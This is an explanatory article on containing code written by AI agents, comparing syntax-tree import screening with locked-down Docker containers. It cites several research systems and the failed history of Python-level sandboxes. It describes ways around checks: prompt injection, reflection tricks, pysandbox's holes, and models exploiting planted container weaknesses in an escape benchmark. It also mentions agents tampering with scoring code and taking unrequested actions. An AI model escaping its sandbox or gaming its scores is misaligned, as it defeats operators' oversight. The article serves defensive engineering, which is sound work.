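# Running code written by AI agents: import screening combined with locked-down containers

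## What has to be contained, and how the two layers fit together

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses a series of actions toward a goal that a person has set. It may read files, search the web or call other programs. Many agents also write programs and run them immediately, with no person reading the code first. Developers commonly run this code with two layers of protection. The first is an import screen, which inspects a program before it runs and rejects it if it loads forbidden modules (packages of ready-made code, for instance for opening network connections). The second is a locked-down container, a closed-off environment with no network access, a read-only filesystem and limits on memory, processor use and time.

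### Why agents run their own code

Language models are unreliable at arithmetic, so *CEDAR* (2026), a data-science agent, has its model write Python for the computations. The data can stay on the user's machine, because the code reads the full files there and only snapshots and summary statistics go to the model. When a block of code fails, the system sends the model the error message and asks for a rewrite, which fixes missing imports and mismatched types without human help.

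Agents that work on software run far more code than this. According to *Sandlock* (2026), a proposal for confining agents on Linux, a single task may install packages, run tests, fetch web pages and execute generated snippets dozens of times a minute. Nobody can read and approve programs at that pace. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), cites a review of 290 public misuse reports from 13 agent frameworks. The reviewers found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and sitting through constant requests for approval. Containment is meant to avoid that choice, but it is easy to neglect. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which probes systems for weaknesses, assessed agents for six months and found tools for running arbitrary code among the recurring failings in exploitable agents.

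### Three sources of harm

Some harm is accidental. A program meant to clear a temporary folder might delete the wrong one, or an endless loop might use up the memory of a shared machine. Because nobody designed these mistakes to get past a check, a check that looks for their usual form has a fair chance of catching them. Rashidi also cites a measurement of harmless but unrequested actions, which agents took at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. These actions are less serious than deleting the wrong folder, but they show that agents stray outside their instructions even without an attacker.

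In prompt injection, a model follows instructions that an outsider has hidden in data it reads, such as a web page, a file or the output of a tool. *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a system for studying DNA sequences in which a language model writes small analysis functions and the system runs them. The prompts contain rows of the user's data, so a malicious input file could steer the model into writing harmful code. The attacker chooses what that code should do and may know what the screen checks for. Rashidi distinguishes injection, which affects what a model decides, from execution security, which concerns what happens once the decision reaches the operating system. Containment addresses the second problem. Even an attacker who fully controls the model's output gains nothing from an action that the execution layer blocks.

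Harm can also start with the model, which may go past its limits if they prevent it from reaching a goal. If a task rewards a high score, for example, the model may tamper with the scoring program instead of doing the work. Rashidi describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test whose designers planted known weaknesses in containers, and reports that capable models could find and exploit them. Because the test assigned escape as the task, it doesn't show how often models would try to escape unasked. A model also writes the code itself and, where a system returns error messages for repair, can revise it after every refusal. The author of a poisoned web page usually lacks these advantages.

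### Host, kernel and container

Agent-written code runs on a host, the machine that supplies the processor, memory and disk. The host often holds things worth protecting, such as other people's files, passwords or keys to paid services. Security engineers draw a trust boundary between the code and the host. Anything on the code's side may be faulty or hostile, and the host has to stay safe anyway. An escape happens when code reaches resources outside its boundary.

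A running program is called a process. To use the disk or the network, it must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each request it makes to the kernel, such as to open a file, send data or start another process, is a system call. A program that could make no system calls could still compute, but it could not store or send the result. This makes the kernel the natural place to enforce limits, but it also makes a flaw there very serious. *Isolation Levels*, a guide from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that code that takes over a kernel "controls everything that runs on it".

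A container is a group of processes that the kernel keeps apart from the rest. Linux uses a feature called namespaces to give the group its own filesystem, network and list of processes, and another called cgroups to cap its memory and processor use. In an ordinary container, such as one made with Docker, every system call still goes to the host's kernel, which also serves everything else on the host, so the container is not a separate machine even though it looks like one from the inside.

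### What a syntax tree is

The import screen works on a different object, the program's source code. A parser turns that text into a syntax tree (AST, for "abstract syntax tree"), a structured form in which every import, function call and constant has its own labelled place. Take a program of two lines that prints the square root of two:

```python
import math
print(math.sqrt(2))
```

Slightly simplified, its tree looks like this:

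```
Module
  Import: math
  Expression
    Call: print
      Call: math.sqrt
        Constant: 2
```

A screen goes through the entries in the syntax tree, finds the import of `math` and checks that name against a list. The list can be a blocklist of forbidden modules or an allowlist of the only modules permitted. The screen does this without running the program. Searching the tree also works better than searching the text for words, because a comment that mentions `socket`, Python's module for network connections, would trigger a word search, while Python's parser drops comments. But the tree contains only the name `math`, not what the module will do once the program loads it.

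### One program on its way through AutoResearchClaw

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes an agent system that uses both layers. The system turns a research idea into a finished paper in 23 stages, writing and running its own experiments along the way. Suppose the topic is clustering, one of the 25 in the paper's benchmark, and the system has just written a program that compares three clustering algorithms.

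The program first goes through four checks:

1. The system parses the code, which establishes that it is valid Python.
2. It looks in the tree for forbidden calls. Some of these start other programs or pass commands to the operating system (`os.system`, `os.popen`, `subprocess.run`), and one deletes a whole directory (`shutil.rmtree`). The step also bans four built-in functions that turn text into code or load modules by name (`eval`, `exec`, `compile`, `__import__`).
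3. It compares the imports with a blocklist of nine modules. Six deal with network connections or mail (`socket`, `http`, `urllib`, `requests`, `ftplib`, `smtplib`). The others start processes, call compiled code directly or handle signals between processes (`subprocess`, `ctypes`, `signal`).
4. It compares the imports with an allowlist.

Having both lists is a little odd, since a strict allowlist makes a blocklist redundant. The reason may be that the system treats some violations as errors, which block the program, and others as warnings, which it only logs. Liu and colleagues do not specify which violations fall into which class. This matters because an allowlist that only produces warnings would not block any program. Before running the code, the system also checks it for scientific defects, such as two experimental conditions with identical implementations or hard-coded results.

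If the clustering program passes, the system starts a Docker container for it alone and removes the container after the run. The program runs under the ordinary user account of whoever started the system, not as root, the administrator account with nearly unlimited powers. It gets 8 GB of memory and 2 GB of shared memory, and the system stops it after a set time, by default 300 to 600 seconds. The container has more than 80 scientific packages already installed. Common datasets such as CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, are in folders that the program can read but not change.

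Liu and colleagues also put the functions that report the experiment's results in a read-only module, to keep generated code from redefining its own measurements. They cut the network during the experiment partly to keep a program from downloading ready-made results. Both precautions address the third source of harm, a program that tries to get the score without doing the work.

Experiments often fail, and the system then reads the error, has the model write a targeted fix and runs the program again. In the published pseudocode, validation happens before this repair loop and is not repeated inside it. The actual software may well repeat the checks, but if it follows the pseudocode exactly, a repaired program runs unscreened and the container is the only layer of protection left.

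Other systems also screen code before starting a container, which makes sense because rejected code then skips the container's startup time. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that parses the code, applies some 50 to 100 detection rules to the syntax tree, allows for a human approval request, and then allocates a container. Parsing time grows linearly with the length of the code. Starting a container takes 200 to 500 milliseconds, or about 50 if the system keeps a pool of them ready. The whole procedure adds 0.3 to 0.8 seconds from a cold start.

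### Where AutoResearchClaw is looser than the strict pattern

In the strict form of the second layer, the container never has network access, and the program cannot write to the root filesystem, the folders that hold the container's own tools and settings. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, uses this form by default in production. Nearly all of its Docker settings differ from AutoResearchClaw's.

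| | Liu and colleagues | *EffGen* |
|---|---|---|
| Network | On while dependencies and data arrive, off during the experiment | None |
| Filesystem | Read-only datasets and scoring module; no read-only root described | Read-only root |
| Privileges | Ordinary user account | All Linux capabilities (separate pieces of root's power) removed |
| Memory | 8 GB, plus 2 GB shared | 256 MB |
| Number of processes | No limit described | At most 100 |

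The memory allowance is larger because machine-learning experiments do not fit in 256 MB. The network access is a more serious departure. AutoResearchClaw offers four network policies: `none`, `full`, `pip_only` (pip is Python's package installer) and the default, `setup_only`. Under the default, the network stays open while dependencies are installed and data is fetched, then closes before the experiment begins. Installing a package can run scripts written by strangers, and *Sandlock* counts package scripts among the code that an attacker may have influenced. Such code can therefore reach the network during setup.

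Systems also differ in how they block network access. AutoResearchClaw applies firewall rules inside the container just before the experiment script starts, so the connection remains in place and isolation depends on those rules. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), a project that had to execute millions of code files, like AutoResearchClaw, allows network access while packages install. It then ends every process left over from that stage and runs the main stage in a new network namespace with no connectivity.

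The missing read-only root is a smaller problem. Docker removes the container after each run, so changes to its filesystem do not carry over to the next experiment. During the run, though, only ordinary file permissions keep the program from altering the other software installed in the container.

### Three views of which layer to trust

Developers and security teams disagree about how much each layer is worth. Some think screening is useful. *STELP* (2026), a system for checking and running model-written programs, reports blocked calls to the model, and in one example the model then produced a safe version with the same logic. *SeqMaestro* claims only that its screen makes accidental or casual misuse difficult, and concedes that only isolating the process would stop a patient adversary. Others think only the operating system's boundary counts. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks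 in Agentic AI Systems* warns that attackers can write prompts that evade filters and misuse trusted library functions. NVIDIA argues elsewhere that an application can no longer see what a process does once it has started it, while operating system controls cover every process however it began. A third group agrees but thinks an ordinary container is still too weak, because agent-written code shares a kernel with everything else on the host. METR advises its users to run evaluations at a "strict" level whenever they can work under it. By default, this level either has a substitute program answer the code's system calls or runs the code in a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

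## The case for screening imports before the code runs

Developers screen imports because the check adds almost no overhead, catches mistakes before the program runs, and produces an error message that identifies what the model should rewrite. They seldom claim that screening alone keeps a host safe.

### What an early check is good for

A locked-down container stops a forbidden action only when the program attempts it. Suppose an experiment computes for ten minutes and then tries to upload its results. If the container has no network access, the upload fails and the ten minutes may be wasted. Before the program starts, a screen finds the import used for that upload, even if the import is in a branch that most runs never reach.

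Importing a Python module runs its top-level code, meaning the statements outside any function. For this reason, *MuninAI* (2026), an agent framework that research groups host themselves, keeps its sandbox active from the first import, not only while it tests the code. An import screen acts earlier, since it can reject a program before Python loads any modules.

The error message matters because a language model has to act on it. In a container without a network, a web request ends in a connection error, which looks like a temporary fault, so the model may try again. A message that names the forbidden module is harder to misinterpret. *SpatialClaw* (2026), a spatial reasoning agent that writes code in short cells, sends such messages back to the model, which revises the cell within the same step.

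Telling the model the rules in advance takes even less work. In *Exploring Structures in Physics Problems*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) test whether models can recognise that a physics problem reduces to a known, solvable one. The model answers with a Python function, and the prompt lists five modules that the function may import and several that it may not. If the code fails to run, the next prompt includes the error, for up to five rounds. Every model configuration eventually passed all the numerical tests, but the feedback also covered wrong numerical answers, so the result doesn't show how much the import messages helped.

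A screen can also enforce rules that an operating system cannot express. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, asked language models to write the weights of small neural networks directly and forbade them to obtain the weights by training or search. An operating system cannot enforce that rule, because training and search run as ordinary arithmetic, just as direct calculation of the weights does. Static checks on the source can at least look for signs of fitting, such as calls to linear-algebra solvers.

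*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a system for checking programs that control a trapped-ion experiment and so need access to the hardware. The system simulates a single path through each script before approving it. Its syntax-tree check rejects scripts that explicitly use a measurement to choose the next hardware operation, because the simulation would not cover the other paths. The paper acknowledges that the same logic, written indirectly, may get past the check.

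### The algorithm

The screen parses the source into a syntax tree and visits every node. At each import, it keeps only the part of the module's name before the first dot, so `urllib.request` becomes `urllib`. It checks this top-level name against its list and returns a reason if the name fails.

The short screen below is an allowlist of four modules. Wang, Li and colleagues permit the same four in DrugClaw, an agent that answers questions about medicines from drug databases (*DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, 2026).

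```python
import ast

ALLOWED = {"json", "math", "re", "statistics"}

def screen(source):
    try:
        tree = ast.parse(source)
    except SyntaxError as error:
        return f"line {error.lineno}: not valid Python"
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            names = [item.name for item in node.names]
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            names = [node.module if node.level == 0 else "(relative)"]
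        else:
            continue
        for name in names:
            top = name.split(".")[0]
            if top not in ALLOWED:
                return f"line {node.lineno}: module '{top}' is not permitted"
    return None
```

Python has two forms of import statement, `import x` and `from x import y`, and the parser represents each with its own node type. The test on `node.level` identifies relative imports, which load a file from the program's own package. That file could have the same name as a permitted module, so the screen rejects all relative imports, as Lehmann does.

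The first program finds the middle value of three numbers:

```python
from statistics import median
print(median([12, 7, 30]))
```

The screen reaches the import node and finds `statistics` on the list. The loop skips the other nodes because none of them is an import. The function returns `None`, which means the program passed the screen and can run and print 12.

The second program asks for a web library:

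```python
import urllib.request

def fetch(address):
    return urllib.request.urlopen(address).read()
```

Here the name shortens to `urllib`, which is not on the list, so the screen returns "line 1: module 'urllib' is not permitted". The program never calls `fetch`, so running it would have sent no request. The screen still rejects it because it checks only which modules a program imports.

The third program builds the name of a file:

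```python
import os
print(os.path.join("results", "table.csv"))
```

`os.path.join` joins two pieces of text and never touches the disk. The import screen still returns "line 1: module 'os' is not permitted", because `os` also contains functions that delete files and start other programs. A model can fix this in one round by writing the path out as plain text.

People find such rejections more annoying. *Enhancing Python Programming Education with an AI-Powered Code Helper* (Amiri and Islam, 2025) describes a tutoring chatbot that blocks more than 75 Python operations. One student complained that it refused `os` in a file-handling project, and 27% of students found the screening too restrictive. The figure comes from feedback on a tool that Amiri and Islam built themselves, so it is only a rough guide. When a model writes the code, each needless rejection requires another round of generation.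 The short screen above adds rounds when a program has several faults, because it stops at the first one. A version that collected every fault before returning would need fewer.

### Blocklists and allowlists

Swapping the allowlist for a blocklist only requires changing the test in the code to "if the name is on the list", but the blocklist then lets through every module that its author did not think of.

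The blocklist in *MoMHa* (2026) shows how many modules a developer has to consider. In this system a model writes and improves harnesses, the programs that manage another model's prompts and calls. The list names 16 modules "and others". One of them is `asyncio`, which programmers know mainly for scheduling tasks but which can also open network connections. A developer who thought only of `socket` and `requests` would have missed it. Any other package on the machine may offer the same functions under a different name.

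MoMHa makes its blocklist stricter or looser depending on the assessed risk of the subject area. That is sensible, but the list still contains modules with many harmless uses, such as `pathlib` and `glob`, which deal with file paths. A blocklist is attractive mainly because it lets ordinary programs run, and it becomes less attractive as it grows.

The best reason to prefer an allowlist to a blocklist is that its omissions are easier to notice. If an allowlist omits a useful module, the screen rejects a harmless program, and somebody notices and adds the module. If a blocklist omits a dangerous module, nothing visible happens. This difference matters even if nobody is attacking the system.

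How long an allowlist has to be depends on the task. DrugClaw's four modules are enough because its programs only query a database and summarise the records. Wang and colleagues report that their checks reject fewer than 1% of these programs. Zhao and Zhao permit 12 modules, including the numerical packages NumPy and SciPy. That is more than the five in their prompt, so a model can stray slightly from its instructions without losing a round. Lehmann permits 24. An agent that may be asked for any kind of data analysis would need many more, and DrugClaw's low rejection rate doesn't show how often the checks would reject such an agent's programs.

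Longer lists also allow more than their length suggests, because allowing a package allows everything in it. NumPy, for example, can read and write files, so Lehmann allows NumPy but separately rejects its file functions, such as `load`, `save` and `memmap`.

### Forbidden functions, attributes and statements

A Python program can do a lot without an import statement. The built-in function `open` reads and writes files, `eval` and `exec` run text as code, and `__import__` loads a module whose name the program can build at runtime. An import check alone would miss all of these, so most screens also forbid a list of built-ins. *SeqMaestro* refuses any reference to `open`, `eval`, `exec`, `compile` and `getattr`, even if the program never calls them.

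The function `getattr` is on that list because it can get around a further check, on attributes. An attribute is a name that follows a dot, like `sqrt` in `math.sqrt`. Attributes whose names begin with two underscores are for Python's own use, and they can lead from an object to its class, and from there to other parts of the running program. Programmers use the term reflection for a program's ability to look up and use its own objects, names and modules. *SeqMaestro* and Lehmann refuse every attribute that begins with two underscores. With `getattr`, a program could fetch an attribute whose name appears only as text, and a check that reads attribute names would miss it.

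Many libraries write files through object methods. *SpatialClaw* also searches the program's text for patterns such as `.save` and `.to_csv`, which its tree check may miss. This works but is crude, because the source shows the name `save` but not the type of object it belongs to, so the call could write a file or only store a value in memory.

*MuninAI* ran into the same limit with constants. It requires programs to use references for data taken from documents, rather than literal numbers. Banning all literal numbers proved unenforceable because a measured value and an ordinary setting have the same syntax, so the system applies the rule based on where a value came from.

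Some screens also forbid whole kinds of statement. DrugClaw rejects nine, including `while` loops, class definitions, `global` declarations and `lambda` (a short way of defining a function). Wang and colleagues want to exclude loops with no fixed end, hidden communication through shared variables, and constructs that make a program harder to analyse. Banning `while` doesn't guarantee that a program finishes soon, because a `for` loop over a very long range can run for hours. DrugClaw therefore also has a hard time limit, which stops fewer than 0.5% of its database calls.

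Other rules govern the program's structure. *SeqMaestro* permits only imports and function definitions at the top level, so loading a generated file does little beyond defining functions. *MoMHa* requires a class called `Harness` with two particular methods. That rule catches programs that the next stage could not use, though it has little to do with security.

Lehmann's figures give some idea of the effect of strict rules on statements. His screen rejects forbidden names but only flags suspicious constructs, and a flag never changes a score. Of the 3,719 networks the models delivered, 210 had a flag, 193 of them for a `while` loop. Leaving out every flagged network changes none of the study's results by more than 0.023. A ban on `while` would have excluded about 5% of the networks, at least until the models stopped using it, with almost no effect on the findings.

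In another part of the study, models wrote game-playing programs under instructions not to simulate the game or search through possible moves. The static check flagged 56 of 138 programs for containing a queue, a heap or a step function, although the instructions allowed some uses of these, such as measuring distances within the current picture. Among the main models' programs, the flagged ones scored slightly lower than the unflagged ones (0.38 against 0.44), so the flags did not single out programs that had gained by cheating. Rejecting the flagged programs would have removed about two in five for little reason.

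### Repeating the check while the program runs

A program can compute a module's name while it runs, and the syntax tree does not contain such computed values. Lehmann therefore applies his allowlist twice, once to the tree and once through an import hook, a function that Python calls whenever the running program tries to import a module. The hook receives the complete name, even if the program computed it.

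NumPy itself imports `os`, so an import hook that blocked every import of `os` would break NumPy even when the allowlist permits it. Either the hook has to distinguish the program's imports from the library's, or the system has to load the permitted libraries before switching the hook on.

Built-in functions can be restricted in the same way. *SeqMaestro* executes code with a minimal set of them and a restricted import mechanism. DrugClaw gives programs only 24 built-in names, such as `len`, `sorted` and `print`, so a call to `open` would fail even if the tree check missed it.

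DrugClaw must also give each program an object for querying its database, and that object belongs to the host process. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could try to use the object to reach the rest of that process. The program therefore receives a proxy instead of the object itself, which passes on ordinary requests and refuses access to the attributes needed for reflection.

Run-time checks of this kind detect more than a check of the syntax tree does, but they run inside the same Python interpreter as the code they restrict. If the code gets past one, it can do whatever the interpreter's process can do.

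### From the check to the execution

A screen is useful only if the program that runs is the program it inspected. The obvious way to build one is to parse the text, check the syntax tree, and then give the text to Python, which parses it again. This works only if the text and the parser both stay the same between the check and the run. Another process may change the file, a later step may edit the text, or the machine that runs the code may have a different version of Python. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

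*SeqMaestro* closes the gap between checking the code and running it by compiling the inspected tree directly. Python's `compile` function accepts a tree as well as text, so the system doesn't have to parse the source a second time. Zhao and Zhao check the model's code and then paste its text into a longer script, which a new Python process parses again. The difference probably doesn't matter if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

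Compiling the syntax tree is harder if the code has to run in a container, because compiled Python depends on the interpreter version. A system can instead save the text once, record its cryptographic fingerprint, and check that the fingerprint still matches just before running the code with the same Python version. A program needs a new check after each correction, but the published pseudocode of AutoResearchClaw omits this check from its repair loop.

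In some tools, the check does not control whether the code runs. *LLM Sandbox* (Huynh, 2026) is a Python package that runs generated code in containers and other sandboxes and lets developers define security policies for it. Its `is_safe` function checks a program against the policy and returns a verdict, but `run` executes the program whatever the verdict was. The documentation warns about this prominently, but a developer who writes a policy and then calls only `run` will execute code in the sandbox without screening it. A single function that checks and then executes would be harder to misuse.

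Faults in the screen raise a similar problem. *OpenAI4S* (2026), an agent system for scientific work, by default refuses code with clear signs of an attack and allows everything else. In an optional mode, a language model judges the doubtful cases. If the model's verdict is unreadable, the system treats the code as unsafe, but if the model is missing or the call to it fails, the code runs. A screen that failed closed would refuse to run any code it could not finish checking.

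Parsing hostile source also carries a risk, even though the parser never executes it. According to the documentation of Python's `ast` module, source that is large or complex enough can crash the interpreter because of depth limits on its stack, the memory that keeps track of nested work. Since the screen usually runs before the container starts, such a crash could take down the agent. The system should therefore limit the length of the source, parse it in a separate process with limits on time and memory, and reject the program if that process dies.

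### Accidents and attackers

DrugClaw, SeqMaestro and the two other research systems use similar checks, but what they expect of them differs.

| | Permitted modules | Where accepted code runs | What the checks are meant to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | Restricted interpreter with a time limit | Unsafe code, including attempts to reach the host process through Python's objects |
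| *SeqMaestro* | A short list | Restricted interpreter | Accidental or casual misuse |
| Zhao and Zhao | 12 | Separate process with a 30-second limit | Accidental access to files or the network |
| Lehmann | 24 | Separate process in an empty folder, with time limits | Accidental reading of data, fitting of parameters or embedding of tables |

Zhao and Zhao call their verifier "an integrity check on a cooperative proposer, not an adversarial sandbox" and say that deliberate attempts to bypass the allowlist may succeed. Lehmann also assumes that whoever writes the code is not adversarial. This assumption is reasonable for both studies because the models had a task to solve and no hostile data to read, and the most likely harm was a spoiled measurement. Both studies also limit the environment variables available to the process that runs the code. Zhao and Zhao's process inherits only 11 named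 variables from its parent, so passwords and access keys stored in the parent's environment never reach the generated program.

*SeqMaestro* includes rows from user-supplied files in its prompts, so the person who prepared a file may be an attacker. According to the paper, the system does not attempt to isolate the process. Its checks suit a laboratory that analyses its own data better than a public service that accepts files from strangers.

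The systems also differ in what they do with rejected code. Zhao and Zhao let the model try again, while *SeqMaestro* discards the function and counts the failure. If a prompt begins to produce unusable code, the number of candidates falls. DrugClaw skips the generated program and sends the original query to the database, so the user still gets an answer. It logs the failure without showing it to the user, which is convenient, but somebody has to read the logs to notice a run of suspicious programs.

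Wang and colleagues also considered a deliberate attacker, whom their proxy is meant to stop. Their rejection rate of under 1% is good evidence that a narrow allowlist need not interfere with ordinary work. That rate comes from the programs that DrugClaw normally writes, and the rate for hostile programs could be quite different.

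## The case for relying on the operating system

No list of forbidden names can cover every way a Python program can reach a function, but the program still needs a system call to access a file or the network. People who rely on the operating system therefore put the check at the system call. The kernel allows or refuses each call based on the rights of the process that made it, regardless of the source code.

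### Checking actions instead of source code

The `os.path.join` program that the import screen rejected runs normally in a locked-down container because it does nothing the container blocks. A program that tries to fetch a web page fails there, whether it uses `urllib`, a compiled library or a separate command-line tool, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance which packages can open a connection.

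Each process also passes its limits on to every process it starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes how attackers get around an application's list of permitted commands by calling a restricted tool through an approved one. This doesn't get them past the kernel's limits, because the restricted tool inherits the limits of the program that called it. NVIDIA considers blocks on individual commands redundant when such limits are in place, but still useful in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

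A syntax-tree check has to be written for a particular language. *CodeAlchemy* executes code in 14 languages, so it would need 14 checks, but the same sandbox works for all of them.

### Attempts to confine Python from inside

Python once had an official way to run untrusted code without help from the operating system. According to the Python documentation's *Restricted Execution*, trusted code set up a "padded cell" with limited permissions and ran the untrusted code inside it. The `rexec` module supplied restricted versions of `eval`, `exec` and the import statement. The `Bastion` module wrapped an object so that code could use only some of its attributes, much as DrugClaw's proxy does.

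Python 2.3, released in 2003, disabled the rexec and Bastion modules because they had known security holes that were not easy to fix. The Python documentation's *rexec* page adds that carefully written code could exploit some of these holes. When a user asked four years later whether the problems had gone away, Genellina (2007), in *recec & Bastion*, answered that an old demonstration of the holes still worked if the modules were turned back on.

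Victor Stinner, a core Python developer, then spent three years on another attempt before giving up, for reasons he explains in *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013). A developer called Tav had written a small sandbox that hid sensitive attributes and challenged Python's core developers to break it. It was quickly broken. Stinner thought the idea was worth pursuing, and in June 2010 he released pysandbox, which had more protections. The first vulnerability was found three months later. Others followed, and the fixes removed ordinary Python features until sandboxed programs could not even delete an entry from a dictionary.

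In 2013 a security challenge exposed two more holes in less than a day. Stinner had blocked the functions for opening files to protect their contents, but a built-in function with a different purpose could still disclose those contents through its error messages. He fixed both holes but still concluded that pysandbox was "broken by design".

One of his reasons was that pysandbox depended on the whole Python interpreter being free of mistakes, and two directories of Python 3.4 alone held more than 126,000 lines of C. He also found pysandbox useless in practice for anything more complex than simple arithmetic. He advised putting the entire Python process inside an external sandbox. Coghlan (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, replied that the only mechanisms he even remotely trusted were those provided by the platform, such as Linux containers and SELinux, an access-control system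 for Linux. He thought that even Lua, which has a much smaller attack surface than Python, was hard to secure within a process.

Google had apparently reached a similar view earlier. Stinner found seven vulnerabilities in an hour in the Python sandbox that came with Google's App Engine hosting service. According to Stinner (2010), in *Challenge*, Google told him that this sandbox only helped developers test their programs. It imitated the real one, which worked at the level of the operating system.

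Python 3.8 later added audit hooks, functions that Python calls when a program does something sensitive, such as opening a file. *PEP 578*, the proposal that introduced them (Dower, 2018), describes them as a way for security tools to observe the runtime and optionally limit it. Stinner (2019), in *PEP 578*, quotes the line "This is not sandboxing" from a draft. The organisers of a hacking contest used the hooks to build a sandbox anyway, and Python's security team received several reports of flaws as a result. Stinner, writing on Python's bug tracker as vstinner (2021), pointed out that the design explicitly excludes this use.

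This history is strong evidence against running hostile code in a restricted interpreter with no other protection. It is weaker evidence against putting an import screen in front of a container, which none of these projects tried. Pysandbox also aimed to support much more of Python than DrugClaw, which supports four modules and forbids nine kinds of statement. PEP 578 only states what it isn't meant for and doesn't report that anything failed.

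Stinner's point about the amount of code also counts against relying on the operating system, because the Linux kernel is far larger than the Python interpreter. The best answer is that kernel developers have always had to keep one user's processes away from another's, while Python's designers wanted programs to be able to inspect themselves. A flaw in the kernel can still break the isolation of every container on the machine.

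### A locked-down container, option by option

The following command runs one agent-written program in Docker with all the usual restrictions:

```
docker run --rm --name job-17 \
  --network none \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=64m \
  --memory 512m --memory-swap 512m \
  --cpus 1 --pids-limit 64 \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/jobs/17,dst=/work,readonly \
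  python:3.13-slim python /work/program.py
```

The last two lines place the program in a read-only folder and start Python from a standard image, the bundle of files that becomes the container's filesystem. The `--rm` flag deletes the container after the run.

`--network none` gives the program a new network namespace that contains only the loopback interface, through which processes in the container can communicate. No route leads to another machine, so the kernel has no traffic to filter. If the program tries to connect to a numeric address, it gets the error "Network is unreachable", and if it tries to look up a name such as `example.com`, the lookup fails.

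`--read-only` makes every attempt to write to the root filesystem fail with "Read-only file system". Many programs need somewhere to put temporary files, so `--tmpfs` adds a 64 MB scratch area in memory at `/tmp`, whose contents disappear when the container stops. A read-only filesystem prevents tampering, but the program can still read any file in the image or the mounted folder that its user account has permission to read. A developer who wants to keep a file secret therefore has to leave it out of both.

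`--user 1000:1000` starts the program as ordinary user 1000 instead of root. The kernel checks this number against each file's owner and permissions and rejects forbidden requests with "Permission denied". A user namespace can give a container its own user numbering, but Docker doesn't set one up by default, so user 1000 in the container is also user 1000 on the host. On many Linux machines, that is the first regular user's account. If a developer mounts that user's folder in the container, the program has the owner's rights to its files unless the mount is read-only.

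`--cap-drop ALL` removes every Linux capability, such as the power to change network settings or mount filesystems. An ordinary user doesn't hold these powers, but the option also keeps programs in the container from acquiring them. A program that needs one gets the error "Operation not permitted".

Some programs, such as `sudo`, run with the rights of the program file's owner instead of those of the user who started them. The `no-new-privileges` option sets a flag that stops the kernel from granting these extra rights, so `sudo` exits with an error. Every child process inherits the flag, and no process can clear it.

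Docker applies a default seccomp filter unless a developer turns it off, so the command doesn't need an option for it. The kernel runs this filter on every system call before carrying it out. Docker's version allows the calls that ordinary programs use and blocks several dozen others, including those for loading kernel modules and restarting the machine. A seccomp filter checks only the call's number and its numeric arguments. It can't read a file name stored at a memory address, so it could block opening files altogether but not opening one particular file.

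### Memory, processors, processes and time

The 512 MB memory limit covers all processes in the container combined, including anything they store in the scratch area. If they reach it and the kernel cannot free any memory, the kernel kills one of them. Python usually cannot raise an error first, so the program dies and the agent may see only exit code 137. Setting `--memory-swap` to the same value keeps the container from using disk space as extra memory.

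`--cpus 1` limits the container to one core's worth of processor time. The kernel pauses processes that use up their share early, so the program runs more slowly but gets no error. Numerical libraries often start a thread for every core on the host, which slows them further. A developer can prevent this by also setting the number of threads. *MuninAI* sets both the thread count and the processor quota, so that when the cluster only runs language models, an operator can throttle its code-running agent to one or two cores instead of shutting it down.

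`--pids-limit 64` limits a container to 64 processes and threads in total. At the limit, attempts to create another fail with "Resource temporarily unavailable", and the existing ones keep running.

None of these options stops a program that runs forever, so the program that supervises the container needs a timer. When the time is up, it gives a second command:

```
docker kill job-17
```

The kernel then ends the container's first process and all the others with it, and the program cannot prevent this. A timer around the original `docker run` command would be less reliable, because that command is only a client and the container can keep running after it exits. A timer inside Python would be worse still, and Stinner had to remove the one in pysandbox because it had no effect on long computations in C, the language in which many numerical functions are written.

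| Limit | Accident it stops | What it leaves uncapped |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A dataset too large for the machine, or a list that keeps growing | Memory on a graphics card; the number of containers |
| Scratch area | Temporary files that fill the disk | Files in any mounted folder that is writable |
| Processor | A calculation that takes every core | Total running time; disk traffic |
| Processes | A script that keeps starting copies of itself | The number of files each process opens |
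| Time | An endless loop, or a wait for an answer that never comes | Everything the program does before the deadline |

This command doesn't limit how much output a program can produce. A program that prints in a loop can produce gigabytes within a minute, and by default Docker saves all of it in a log on the host's disk, outside the container's read-only filesystem. The supervisor should set a maximum log size, or read the output itself and stop the container after a fixed number of bytes. Stinner came to favour a separate process partly because it made limits on output, memory and time easier to set.

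CodeAlchemy sets its resource limits with `prlimit` instead of cgroups. Each sandbox allows 30 GB of memory, 30 processes, 1,000 open files and 30 seconds of processor time. The memory limit applies to each process separately, so 30 processes could in principle use 900 GB. The limit on processor time also does little to stop a program that sleeps, since sleeping uses almost no processor time.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

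From its red team's experience with prompt injection, NVIDIA draws up a short list of controls that it considers mandatory for coding agents:

1. Block network connections except to known-good destinations. An attacker could otherwise take remote control of the machine or send its data elsewhere.
2. Block writes outside the agent's workspace. Some files in a user's home folder run automatically when a terminal opens, so a change to one of them can take effect outside the sandbox.
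3. Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

Configuration files need their own rule because many sit inside the workspace, where the agent is otherwise allowed to write. They can contain hooks, which are commands that a coding tool runs at certain events, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA advises against letting users approve an agent's changes to these files with a click, since people who see many requests start to approve them without reading. Anyone who wants to change a configuration file should edit it directly.

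The Docker command above meets all three requirements because the program has no network and can write only to temporary memory. A developer who makes `/work` writable so that an agent can edit a project also has to protect the configuration files in it.

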